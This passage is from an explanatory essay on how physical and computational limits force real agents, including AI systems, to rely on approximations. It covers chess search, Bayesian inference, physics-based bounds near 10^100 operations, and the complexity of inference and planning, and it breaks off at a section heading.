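# Computational limits on intelligence and the approximate models of bounded agents

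## Ideal agents, real agents and the question of computing limits

Theories of rational choice usually describe what an agent should believe and do without accounting for how much calculation this takes. Real agents, whether people, animals or AI systems, have to calculate with limited time, memory and energy. Research on computational limits examines how much these limits matter and whether conclusions about perfect reasoners also hold for reasoners that use approximations.

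Chess is a simple example of the difference. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), describes a procedure for perfect play. The program lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each, and continues until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line must end, because the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards from these endings. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move gives the opponent a won position, and drawn otherwise. A programmer could write this in a few lines of code, and the program would never make a mistake.

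No computer can play chess by searching every line of play to the end. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly 1,000, and 40 such pairs of moves give 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, a machine would need about 10^106 years to choose its opening move, well above the lower bound of 10^90 years that Shannon gave. Chess remained unsolved in 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* noted during that year's world championship match. Players prepare with programs that use neural networks to evaluate positions the programs cannot search to the end.

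A broader argument of the same form starts from the fact that physics allows any agent only a finite number of computing steps. Exact reasoning about a world as rich as ours takes more steps than that, so every real agent relies on approximations. A real agent will therefore differ from an ideal agent, defined as having unlimited computation, in what it represents, how it behaves and how it responds to alignment methods.

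The working definition of alignment in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A common fuller definition also covers an AI's goals and values, but scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Proposals for achieving alignment often start from an ideal agent because its behavior follows from its beliefs and preferences alone, so a theorist can work out what it would do without knowing how to build it.

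Every step of the broad argument is open to challenge. For instance, exact reasoning can be easy even when the tree of possibilities is huge. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon described the known shortcut, which is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches (01, 10 and 11) are such a position, and a player can tell this without any search. If the world were more like Nim than like chess, exact reasoning might be feasible. Approximations might also come so close to the exact answers that the difference didn't matter in practice, or a given alignment method might never have relied on ideal reasoning.

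### Operations, agents and world models

An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as flipping a bit or applying a logic gate (a circuit element that typically combines two bits into one). Programmers usually count in larger units. On the kind of machine Shannon had in mind, a typical instruction was to add the numbers in memory boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. Adding two ten-digit numbers takes one or two hundred gate operations, so the total depends somewhat on what counts as a step, but a factor of a hundred hardly matters for totals like 10^120.

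An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent has to work out a course of action after it receives the goal, while a conventional program follows one that somebody wrote beforehand. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, more formally treat an agent as a policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. Their running example is a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine. The robot can attempt the repair, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer.

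To choose sensibly, the robot needs some idea of what its actions lead to. Its world model is whatever in it lets it predict what follows from a state and an action. More precisely, Richens and colleagues define a world model as any estimate of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a, performed in state s, leads to state s′, as long as the estimate's error stays within some bound ε. For example, if turning a certain bolt frees the panel 90 times in 100 and the robot's model puts the chance at 85%, the model is off by 0.05.

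The model can be a labeled table, or it can be distributed across the weights of a neural network. Either way, it must predict how the world changes. A perfect record of the world's current state that predicts nothing is not a world model in this sense, though some researchers use the phrase that way.

### Updating beliefs and choosing actions

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing beliefs in light of evidence. It represents degrees of belief, called credences, as numbers between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences across a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1. When the agent learns something new, it sets its credence to zero in every possibility that the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

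The encyclopedia's example is the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends passing starlight. In an illustration with invented numbers, a physicist starts with a credence of 0.2 that Einstein's theory is right (in which case light bends), 0.1 that it is wrong but light bends anyway, and 0.7 that it is wrong and light travels straight. These starting credences are the physicist's prior. Observing the bending rules out the third possibility. The remaining two credences sum to 0.3, so the physicist divides each by 0.3 to make them sum to 1, and the credence in Einstein's theory rises from 0.2 to about 0.67.

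Evidence often makes a possibility less likely without ruling it out. Bayes's rule covers that case as well:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". The denominator, P(E), is the hardest part to compute. It is a sum over every possibility under consideration, each weighted by how strongly it predicts the evidence. The sum is easy with three possibilities, but with n yes-or-no questions about the world there are 2^n combinations of answers to add up, unless the problem has some structure that allows a shortcut. This sum is the main reason that exact inference, which means computing the probabilities a model implies with no error, can require so much computation.

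Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. For that, decision theorists add a utility u, a number for how much the agent values each outcome, and score each option by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If the agent values money at face value, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0. For the maintenance robot, if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, expected utility is just the chance of success.

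John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for choosing this way in 1944. They showed that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if its preferences are consistent in the following ways. It can rank all gambles, and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It finds no outcome infinitely better than another, and it keeps its preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

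An ideal agent updates exactly on everything it sees, works out the consequences of every plan and takes the plan with the highest expected utility. Shannon imagined two chess players of this kind. They draw for colours, look over the pieces for a moment and end the game without playing a move, either because one of them resigns or because they agree a draw.

Besides speed, the ideal demands that an agent know every logical consequence of what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the problem in 1967, in a passage that the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality quotes. Suppose a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten digits a 10% chance. But the definition of pi already settles the digit, so a person who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked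 whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

### Bounded agents and their approximations

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and energy for computing. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1955 to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually possess. Foster applies it to current AI agents, which pursue their goals within a finite budget of computing and with only certain tools and permissions. (Richens and colleagues use "bounded agent" for something else: an agent whose chance of reaching its goals is at least some fixed fraction of the best achievable. Their definition puts no limit on its computing power.)

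A bounded agent replaces the exact answer with an approximation, which requires less computation but gives a different answer. Sometimes the size of the error is known. For example, 22/7 differs from pi by less than 0.0013. No such bound is known for chess. The exact value of a position is +1, 0 or −1, for won, drawn or lost. Shannon proposed replacing it with a sum of the pieces' values, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The sum takes almost no time to compute and usually identifies the side with the better position. But a player who is a queen ahead may be about to get checkmated, and Shannon thought that any principle of this kind probably has counterexamples.

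The count is especially unreliable halfway through an exchange, when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back. So a program has to look ahead before it counts, which also takes operations. Looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about 10^9 positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one microsecond per position. Shannon therefore suggested following up the forceful moves and dropping most of the others. Human masters consider far fewer positions. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud about a position, one of them considered 44 positions in all.

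An approximate evaluation differs from an exact one in what it represents, as well as in its accuracy. Shannon's count takes nearly continuous values, so it can distinguish an easy win from a difficult one. An exact player does not represent this difference and has no use for it, because a player who cannot err wins as surely from the smallest winning advantage as from a position with mate on the next move.

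### How costs grow

Whether an agent can compute an exact answer in practice depends on how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than that of some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n.

| n | n² | n³ | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10^30 |
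| 332 | 110,224 | about 37 million | about 10^100 |

At n = 10 the last two columns are nearly equal. After that, each extra unit of n doubles the exponential column, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle an n only ten units larger in the same time. The bottom row matters because 10^100 is a generous round figure for the operations any agent could ever perform. A model of the world with just 332 yes-or-no features has about that many complete states, so an agent would use up all its operations by performing one for each state.

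Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that computer scientists generally call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps it takes grows polynomially with the size of the input, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. For the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, the fastest method Aaronson could cite takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which computer scientists loosely call exponential.

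A problem is intractable if every possible method of solving it, known or unknown, needs resources that grow faster than any polynomial. For factoring, this was still a conjecture when Aaronson wrote. The polynomial boundary is only a rough guide to what is practical. Aaronson points out that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would in practice beat a polynomial one taking n^10000, and that some growth rates, such as n^(log n), fall between polynomial and exponential. Computer scientists keep the boundary because it has so often matched what is practical. Growth rates also describe whole families of problems, whereas chess on an ordinary board is a single problem, so whether it can be solved in practice depends on the actual number of operations required.

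### Uncomputable, physically infeasible, presently unaffordable

People say that a computer "can't" do something when they mean quite different things. Some tasks are uncomputable: no program can do them, however long it runs. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists, even for the humbler job of sorting statements into those that a given formal system can prove, those it can disprove and those it leaves open. Faster hardware is no help here. (AIXI, the best-known formal definition of an ideal agent, is uncomputable as well.)

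Hilbert's question meets a different kind of obstacle when the length of the proof is limited. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked von Neumann about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can do this by checking all 2^n strings of n bits. For n = 1000 that means about 10^301 strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer gets through them. The search is computable but physically infeasible. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment theory, estimates that clever engineering might extract at most perhaps 10^100 computations from this universe. A finite task that needs far more than that is, in practice, as impossible as one that needs an infinitely powerful machine.

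A problem may still be feasible when one method of solving it is not. Gödel pointed out that nobody had shown brute search to be necessary, and that a much faster method would have enormous consequences for mathematics. In chess, Shannon's search through 10^120 lines of play exceeds the limit, but those lines repeatedly pass through the same positions, of which Shannon estimated only about 10^43. A perfect player that stored the result for each position might stay within the limit but still be impractical.

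A computation that is infeasible today can become feasible within a researcher's career. In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta set out to find the result of perfect play in checkers. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build databases of around 39 trillion endgame positions, while a program searched forwards from the opening until the two met. In 2007 they announced that perfect play leads to a draw, according to My Modern Met's *Here’s What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers*.

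Conclusions about one of these limits do not transfer to the others. A proof that a task is uncomputable does not show that a slightly weaker version is hard, and the price of chips in one decade is poor evidence about the limits on agents in the next. The claim that every real agent must approximate, now and in the future, depends on the physical limit, so it matters how many operations physics allows.

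## Where the figure of 10^100 operations comes from

Physicists have derived several separate limits on computing, which depend on how much matter a computer uses, how long it runs and how cold its surroundings are. For a computer that uses everything within reach, these limits range from about 10^90 operations to about 10^120. The figure of 10^100 is a convenient round number within that range, not one that appears in any law of physics.

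### How energy limits speed

An early estimate came from the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann, who conjectured in *Optimization through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. A computer has to hold information in some physical form, such as energy levels, and a computer of mass m has at most E = mc² of energy to divide into levels. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). Finer levels hold more bits but take longer to read. These effects cancel, so the computer reads at most mc²/h bits per second however finely its energy is divided.

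By this calculation, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. Bremermann compared such numbers with the 10^120 lines of play in chess and doubted that speed alone would ever overcome the difficulties of theorem proving and pattern recognition.

The number has held up better than the argument for it. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) points out that quantum mechanics sets no minimum time for measuring an energy to a given accuracy. Quantum mechanics does limit how fast a system can change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first, and a computer normally makes such a change whenever it flips a bit.

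Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, worked out this limit for a system with a given average energy. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The system reaches a fully distinguishable state when the components have drifted so far out of step that the new state has no overlap with the old one. Let Eₙ be the energy of component n, measured from the lowest energy the system can have, and let ħ be h/2π. The overlap is zero at time t only if cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ) both average to zero over the components, each weighted by its share of the state. For every x from zero upwards,

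cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

If we substitute Eₙt/ħ for x and average both sides, the sine and cosine terms vanish, leaving 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy. So the change takes at least πħ/2E seconds, and a system can make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second. This limit applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can change at most half as fast, about 3 × 10^33 times per second for each joule.

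Lloyd applied the two-state rate to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of the mass is available as energy, E is 9 × 10^16 joules and the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about four times mc²/h. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because if N logic gates share the energy equally, each runs at 1/N of the speed.

At this rate, a computer with the mass of the Sun would perform about 10^81 operations per second. It would need about 3 × 10^11 years to reach 10^100 operations, more than twenty times the age of the universe. A computer of 10^42 kilograms, roughly the mass of a large galaxy, would need about seven months.

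Nobody knows how to build such a machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd calculates that its memory would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. For ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, the galaxy-sized computer would take about 30 billion years instead of seven months.

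### The cost of erasing a bit

A speed limit alone does not limit the total number of operations, because a slow computer can run for longer. The total is finite only if the available time is finite or the operations use up a limited resource.

Rolf Landauer showed that a logical operation must turn a certain minimum of energy into heat only if it loses information. Lloyd recounts in a short history of the subject that von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation has this minimum. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. But in the underlying physics, different starting states never merge into one, so the missing information must still exist somewhere. If it is no longer in the computer's memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A NOT gate has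 no minimum because its input can always be worked out from its output.

Under Landauer's principle, a computer releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it loses, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The faint radiation that fills space has a temperature of about 3 K, which lowers the minimum to 3 × 10^-23 joules. Refrigerating the computer below 3 K would not help, because the refrigerator would have to release its heat into the same surroundings.

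The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculate in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that an agent could collect at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules in the entire future. They describe this as comparable to the energy in all the ordinary matter within today's horizon. It is enough energy to erase about 10^90 bits at 3 K.

An agent can avoid most of this energy use, though. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, which lose no information. One of these is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged.

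The drawback is that the computer accumulates leftover bits. To clear them without erasing anything, it can copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps. The gates still need energy to run, but they can return it afterwards, which Lloyd compares to borrowing from a battery. Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones.

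So the limit of 10^90 applies to erasures, not operations. An agent at 3 K could still perform 10^100 operations if it erased at most one bit per ten billion operations.

### The universe so far, and its future

In a second paper, *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the speed limit to everything within the cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The matter there has a mass of about 10^51 kilograms. At 10^51 operations per second per kilogram, it could have performed at most 10^120 operations in the roughly 10^18 seconds since the big bang.

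Lloyd also calculated how much memory this computer could have. A system's memory in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. The number of states would be largest if all the matter turned into radiation, which would give about 10^90 bits. Gravity might allow as many as 10^120 bits, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity to check this with.

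An agent that exists now can use only future computation. The future may allow more of it, because the universe cools as it expands and erasing a bit therefore takes less and less energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilization could perform infinitely many computations with a finite store of energy if it worked in bursts and hibernated in between.

Since Dyson proposed his plan, astronomers have found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the plan fails. Lloyd's count leaves the acceleration out, as *A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) notes. Krauss and Starkman assume that the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space. Distant galaxies then recede ever faster, until no signal from them can reach us. Suppose an agent sends out machines today at nearly the speed of light, and they convert the matter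 they find into radiation and beam it home. They can cover only an eighth of the volume within the horizon of this accelerating universe. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, so that on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The agent therefore collects 1/64 of the energy, which gives the figure of 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

The acceleration also sets a lowest temperature. The horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10^-30 K, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman divide the collected energy by kT ln 2 at this temperature and get a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for all future information processing. The same division gave 10^90 at 3 K, which is 10^30 times hotter. At the present rate of expansion, the radiation in space will take about a trillion years to cool to 3 × 10^-30 K. If the agent instead had its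 machines compute on the spot and collected only the results, the limit would be about a sixth as large.

### Where 10^100 falls

| Limit | Conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle at 3 K | all the energy an agent can collect, spent on erasing | 10^90 erasures |
| Bremermann | the Earth's mass, for the Earth's age | 10^93 bits |
| Lloyd's rate | the Sun's mass, for the present age of the universe | 5 × 10^98 operations |
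| Lloyd's total for the past | all matter within the horizon, since the big bang | 10^120 operations |
| Krauss and Starkman | all the energy an agent can collect, at the lowest temperature | 10^120 bits |

The figure of 10^100 operations, which is also Arbital's rough estimate, is an unproven judgement about where between these limits a real agent might end up. An agent that erased a bit at every step could reach that figure only by waiting some 300 billion years, until its surroundings had cooled below a billionth of a kelvin. An agent that erased almost nothing might perform many more operations than that.

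The exponent could easily be wrong by 10 or 20, but an error of that size matters little for a task where the number of operations grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the total were 10^120 instead of 10^100, an agent that performed one operation for each state of a model could handle 398 yes-or-no features instead of 332.

### What the estimates leave out

Most of the omissions would lower the totals. Correcting a computer's errors means erasing bits, which produces heat. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram computer would overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even then, about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun, would have to flow through a one-liter box. Noise also slows a computer. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), only a narrow class of quantum states changes at exactly the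 maximum speed, and a state with some randomness in every component never does.

Signals also take time to cross a computer. In Lloyd's one-liter machine, each bit can flip about 10^10 times while light travels from one side to the other, so the machine suits only work that splits into many nearly independent parts. The galaxy-sized computer is far more limited, because a large galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across and its distant parts could exchange no messages during the seven-month computation. A smaller computer of the same mass would have shorter delays, but 10^42 kilograms collapse into a black hole at a diameter of about a third of a light-year, and even at that size light could not cross it twice in seven months. Gravity may slow small computers too. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the one-kilogram machine that are a thousand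 times lower than Lloyd's for parallel work, and a billion times lower for work done one step at a time.

A computer would also have difficulty reaching stored information. Aaronson's thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, cites a calculation that about 10^122 bits are accessible in principle to any one experiment. But in a crude model, a classical computer could search only about 10^61 of them before the expansion of the universe carried most of the rest out of reach.

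### What could raise the figure

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can change between distinguishable states, but a computer does not have to make such a change for every operation. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Stephen Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that performs any number of operations, G, while passing through only about three distinguishable states. Its clock is in a combination of a very wide range of readings, so the machine is at many stages of the computation at once and each further step changes its overall state only slightly. The ratio of speed to energy then grows in proportion to G. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals travel. His design saves energy but uses more memory,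 since its clock needs at least one quantum bit for every operation. The rate of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a proven maximum for every machine.

The speed limit already covers quantum computers, but they can do some tasks in fewer operations. A quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps, so with 10^100 operations it could search 10^200 possibilities, enough to cover every combination of 664 yes-or-no features rather than 332. For a few problems, such as factoring, the known gain is far larger.

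New physics could move the limits in either direction. The limit on future computation would rise if the acceleration of the universe's expansion faded, but Krauss and Starkman find that it would be much lower if the acceleration strengthened over time. Aaronson remarks in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that many machines that would outdo every ordinary computer seem possible until one works out the energy they need. They would pack so much energy into so small a space that they would collapse into black holes.

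### Comparison with present-day AI

The largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, xAI's language model. Training, the computation that sets a neural network's weights, took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations for Grok 4, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. That is about 73 powers of ten short of 10^100. A floating-point operation takes perhaps a few thousand gate operations, so the gap is closer to 70 powers of ten when counted in elementary operations. Epoch AI's data cover only announced models whose training compute it can estimate, and larger runs may well exist, but a run a thousand times larger would narrow the gap by only three powers of ten.

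Part of the gap is due to inefficient hardware. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that every logic gate in a conventional chip moves millions of electrons. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient before they came close to Landauer's limit, and that reversible computing could take them further. The millionfold gain accounts for six of the seventy powers of ten. Most of the others come from the amounts of matter, energy and time that the cosmic estimates assume.

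Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If that continued, a single training run would reach 10^100 operations in about a century, so the growth will have to slow long before then. Krauss and Starkman similarly calculated that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, cannot continue for more than 600 years.

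## Which problems exceed the limit, and when approximation helps

An agent with 10^100 operations would use them all filling in a full probability table for 332 yes-or-no variables, leaving none to reason with the table.

A far smaller model can represent the same variables if they form a tree, in which every variable except the root depends directly on one other variable, its parent. The root needs one number, its probability of being a yes. Each of the other 331 variables needs two, one for when its parent is a yes and one for when it is a no. That makes 1 + 2 × 331 = 663 numbers. The agent can find the probability of one variable given observations of others in only a few thousand operations, by working inwards from the tips and summarizing each branch with two numbers.

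The saving comes from leaving out some of the relations between variables. In 1968, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu showed how to find the tree that best fits a given distribution. Their method measures how much the variables in each pair reveal about each other (54,946 pairs for 332 variables), then links the most informative pairs, skipping any link that would close a loop. But a tree built this way can only capture relations between pairs. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent. Even the best tree therefore treats all three as unrelated, and gives a 50% chance of a match even when both coins' results are known.

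A Bayesian network can hold the coin rule because it lets a variable have several parents. If no variable has more than three, a network of 332 variables needs at most 8 × 332 = 2,656 numbers. Working out what a rich model implies can therefore be harder than storing it, and how hard depends on the method.

### Better methods for the same problem

A full table of results for chess would fit within the limit, since chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions according to the computer scientist John Tromp. A full table for Go would exceed the limit by a factor of 10^70, since the usual 19 by 19 board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions by Tromp's count.

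Someone might still find the result of perfect play in Go without examining every position. To prove that a player can win, it is enough to find one good move in each position where that player is to move, ignoring all positions that those moves avoid. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but Schaeffer's team solved it with about 10^14 calculations, reducing the exponent by a third. The same reduction for Go would leave about 10^115 calculations, which is still too many. Halving the exponent would leave 10^85, which is within the limit. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what Go would require.

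Quantum search halves the exponent in the running time of any search, but Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that it can do no better if the only way to learn about candidates is to test them. Larger gains require using structure in the problem.

In the logic problem 3-SAT, a program can use the structure of the input to solve larger problems than exhaustive search can. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Exhaustive search takes 2^n steps for n variables. A program can save work by branching on a clause. For "A or B or C", it tries A true, then A false with B true, then A and B false with C true. This skips the combinations in which all three are false. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a refined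 version from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. With 10^100 steps, it can handle roughly 480 variables, compared with 332 for exhaustive search.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a proof. It is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, though this was still unproved in early December 2026. If they differ, no program can solve any NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

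Many researchers also assumed something stronger, the exponential time hypothesis, by which 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method takes a number of steps whose main factor is

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

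The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. If the unstated constant in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new method would beat exhaustive search only above 65,536 variables, where both methods need far more than 10^100 steps. The result therefore changes what theorists can assume about hardness, but as it stands it may not let any real agent handle even one more variable. Simpler or faster versions could change that. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof within about a month.

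Fortnow adds that the method gives no new results for the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The best method guaranteed to find that trip still takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities, so 10^100 operations would be enough for about 330 cities.

Yet people have solved far larger cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts one with 24,978 places in Sweden, for which 2^n is about 10^7519. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 in March 2003. By June a team had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, so Helsgaun's was within 0.01% of the best possible. Proving that his tour was in fact the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one processor, perhaps 10^19 steps.

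The figure of 2^n is a guarantee for the worst possible list of cities, and the Swedish list is easier than that. Every hardness result below also describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out solving particular instances quickly.

### Inference in Bayesian networks

Gregory Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard by turning any 3-SAT problem into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a network variable with a 50% chance of being true. Each clause becomes a variable with up to three parents, which is true if the clause holds. A chain of further variables combines the clauses, so that the last one, Y, is true exactly when the whole formula is. If s of the 2^n assignments satisfy the formula, then

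P(Y) = s / 2^n

An agent that can compute P(Y) exactly can tell whether s is zero, which solves 3-SAT. The network is small, with at most eight numbers per variable.

In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), Dan Roth showed that exact inference is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. These counting problems form the class #P, which theorists believe is harder than NP.

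An agent might settle for an estimate of P(Y). If it has observed nothing, it can easily get one by drawing the root variables at random, working through the network to Y, and repeating. After 10,000 runs, the fraction in which Y was true will usually be within 0.01 of P(Y), however large the network is.

This method becomes slow when the agent has to account for an unlikely observation. To estimate a probability given that Y is true, the agent has to discard every run in which Y is false, and if P(Y) is 2^-100, it will keep only about one run in 10^30. A cleverer method probably can't avoid this slowness in general, because Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* that estimating such probabilities is NP-hard, even if the allowed error is just under one half.

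Even that little accuracy is enough to solve 3-SAT. An agent with a fast method this accurate can build Cooper's network, suppose that Y is true, and estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the variable is false in every solution, the actual probability is 0 and the estimate must be below one half, and if it is true in every solution, the estimate must be above one half. So if the formula has a solution, at least one remains when the agent sets the variable to the value the estimate favors. The agent fixes that value and repeats the step for each remaining variable. Then it checks the finished assignment, which fails only if the formula has no solution.

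Cooper's network encodes a logic puzzle in which the rules have no exceptions and the observation may be extremely unlikely. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation becomes feasible if none of the network's conditional probabilities is close to zero and the agent has observed only a few variables. A doctor's model of symptoms and diseases may well meet both conditions, but a model of a computer program, where one wrong bit can change the whole result, does not.

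### Planning with hidden information

Choosing actions makes the problem harder again. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) compared agents that always know the state of the world with agents that have only partial information about it. Agents that know the state can find the best plan in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with every yes-or-no feature. For agents with partial information, planning a fixed number of steps ahead is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains all of NP, so these planning problems are at least as hard as 3-SAT and probably harder.

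This is because an agent with partial clues has to plan for everything it might learn. Suppose the maintenance robot cannot see the fault inside the machine. At each step it chooses one of two actions and then gets a yes-or-no reading. A plan for nine steps has to name an action for each of 511 possible situations: one at the start, two after the first reading, four after the second, and so on. There are 2^511 such plans, about 10^154, so the robot could not compare them one by one. Working backwards from the last step takes far less computation, because the robot then handles each situation only once. But the number of situations still doubles with every reading, and 332 readings would exhaust the budget.

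The problem is uncomputable when it has no fixed end date. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (2003) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* that no program can always decide whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. Approximating the best achievable probability is also uncomputable. Changing the goal slightly, so that each step counts for, say, 1% less than the one before, makes approximation possible. Whatever happens after a few thousand steps then hardly matters, and the agent can compute a plan's value to any accuracy by ignoring steps far enough ahead, though the computation may still take far too long to carry out.

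### What makes approximation work

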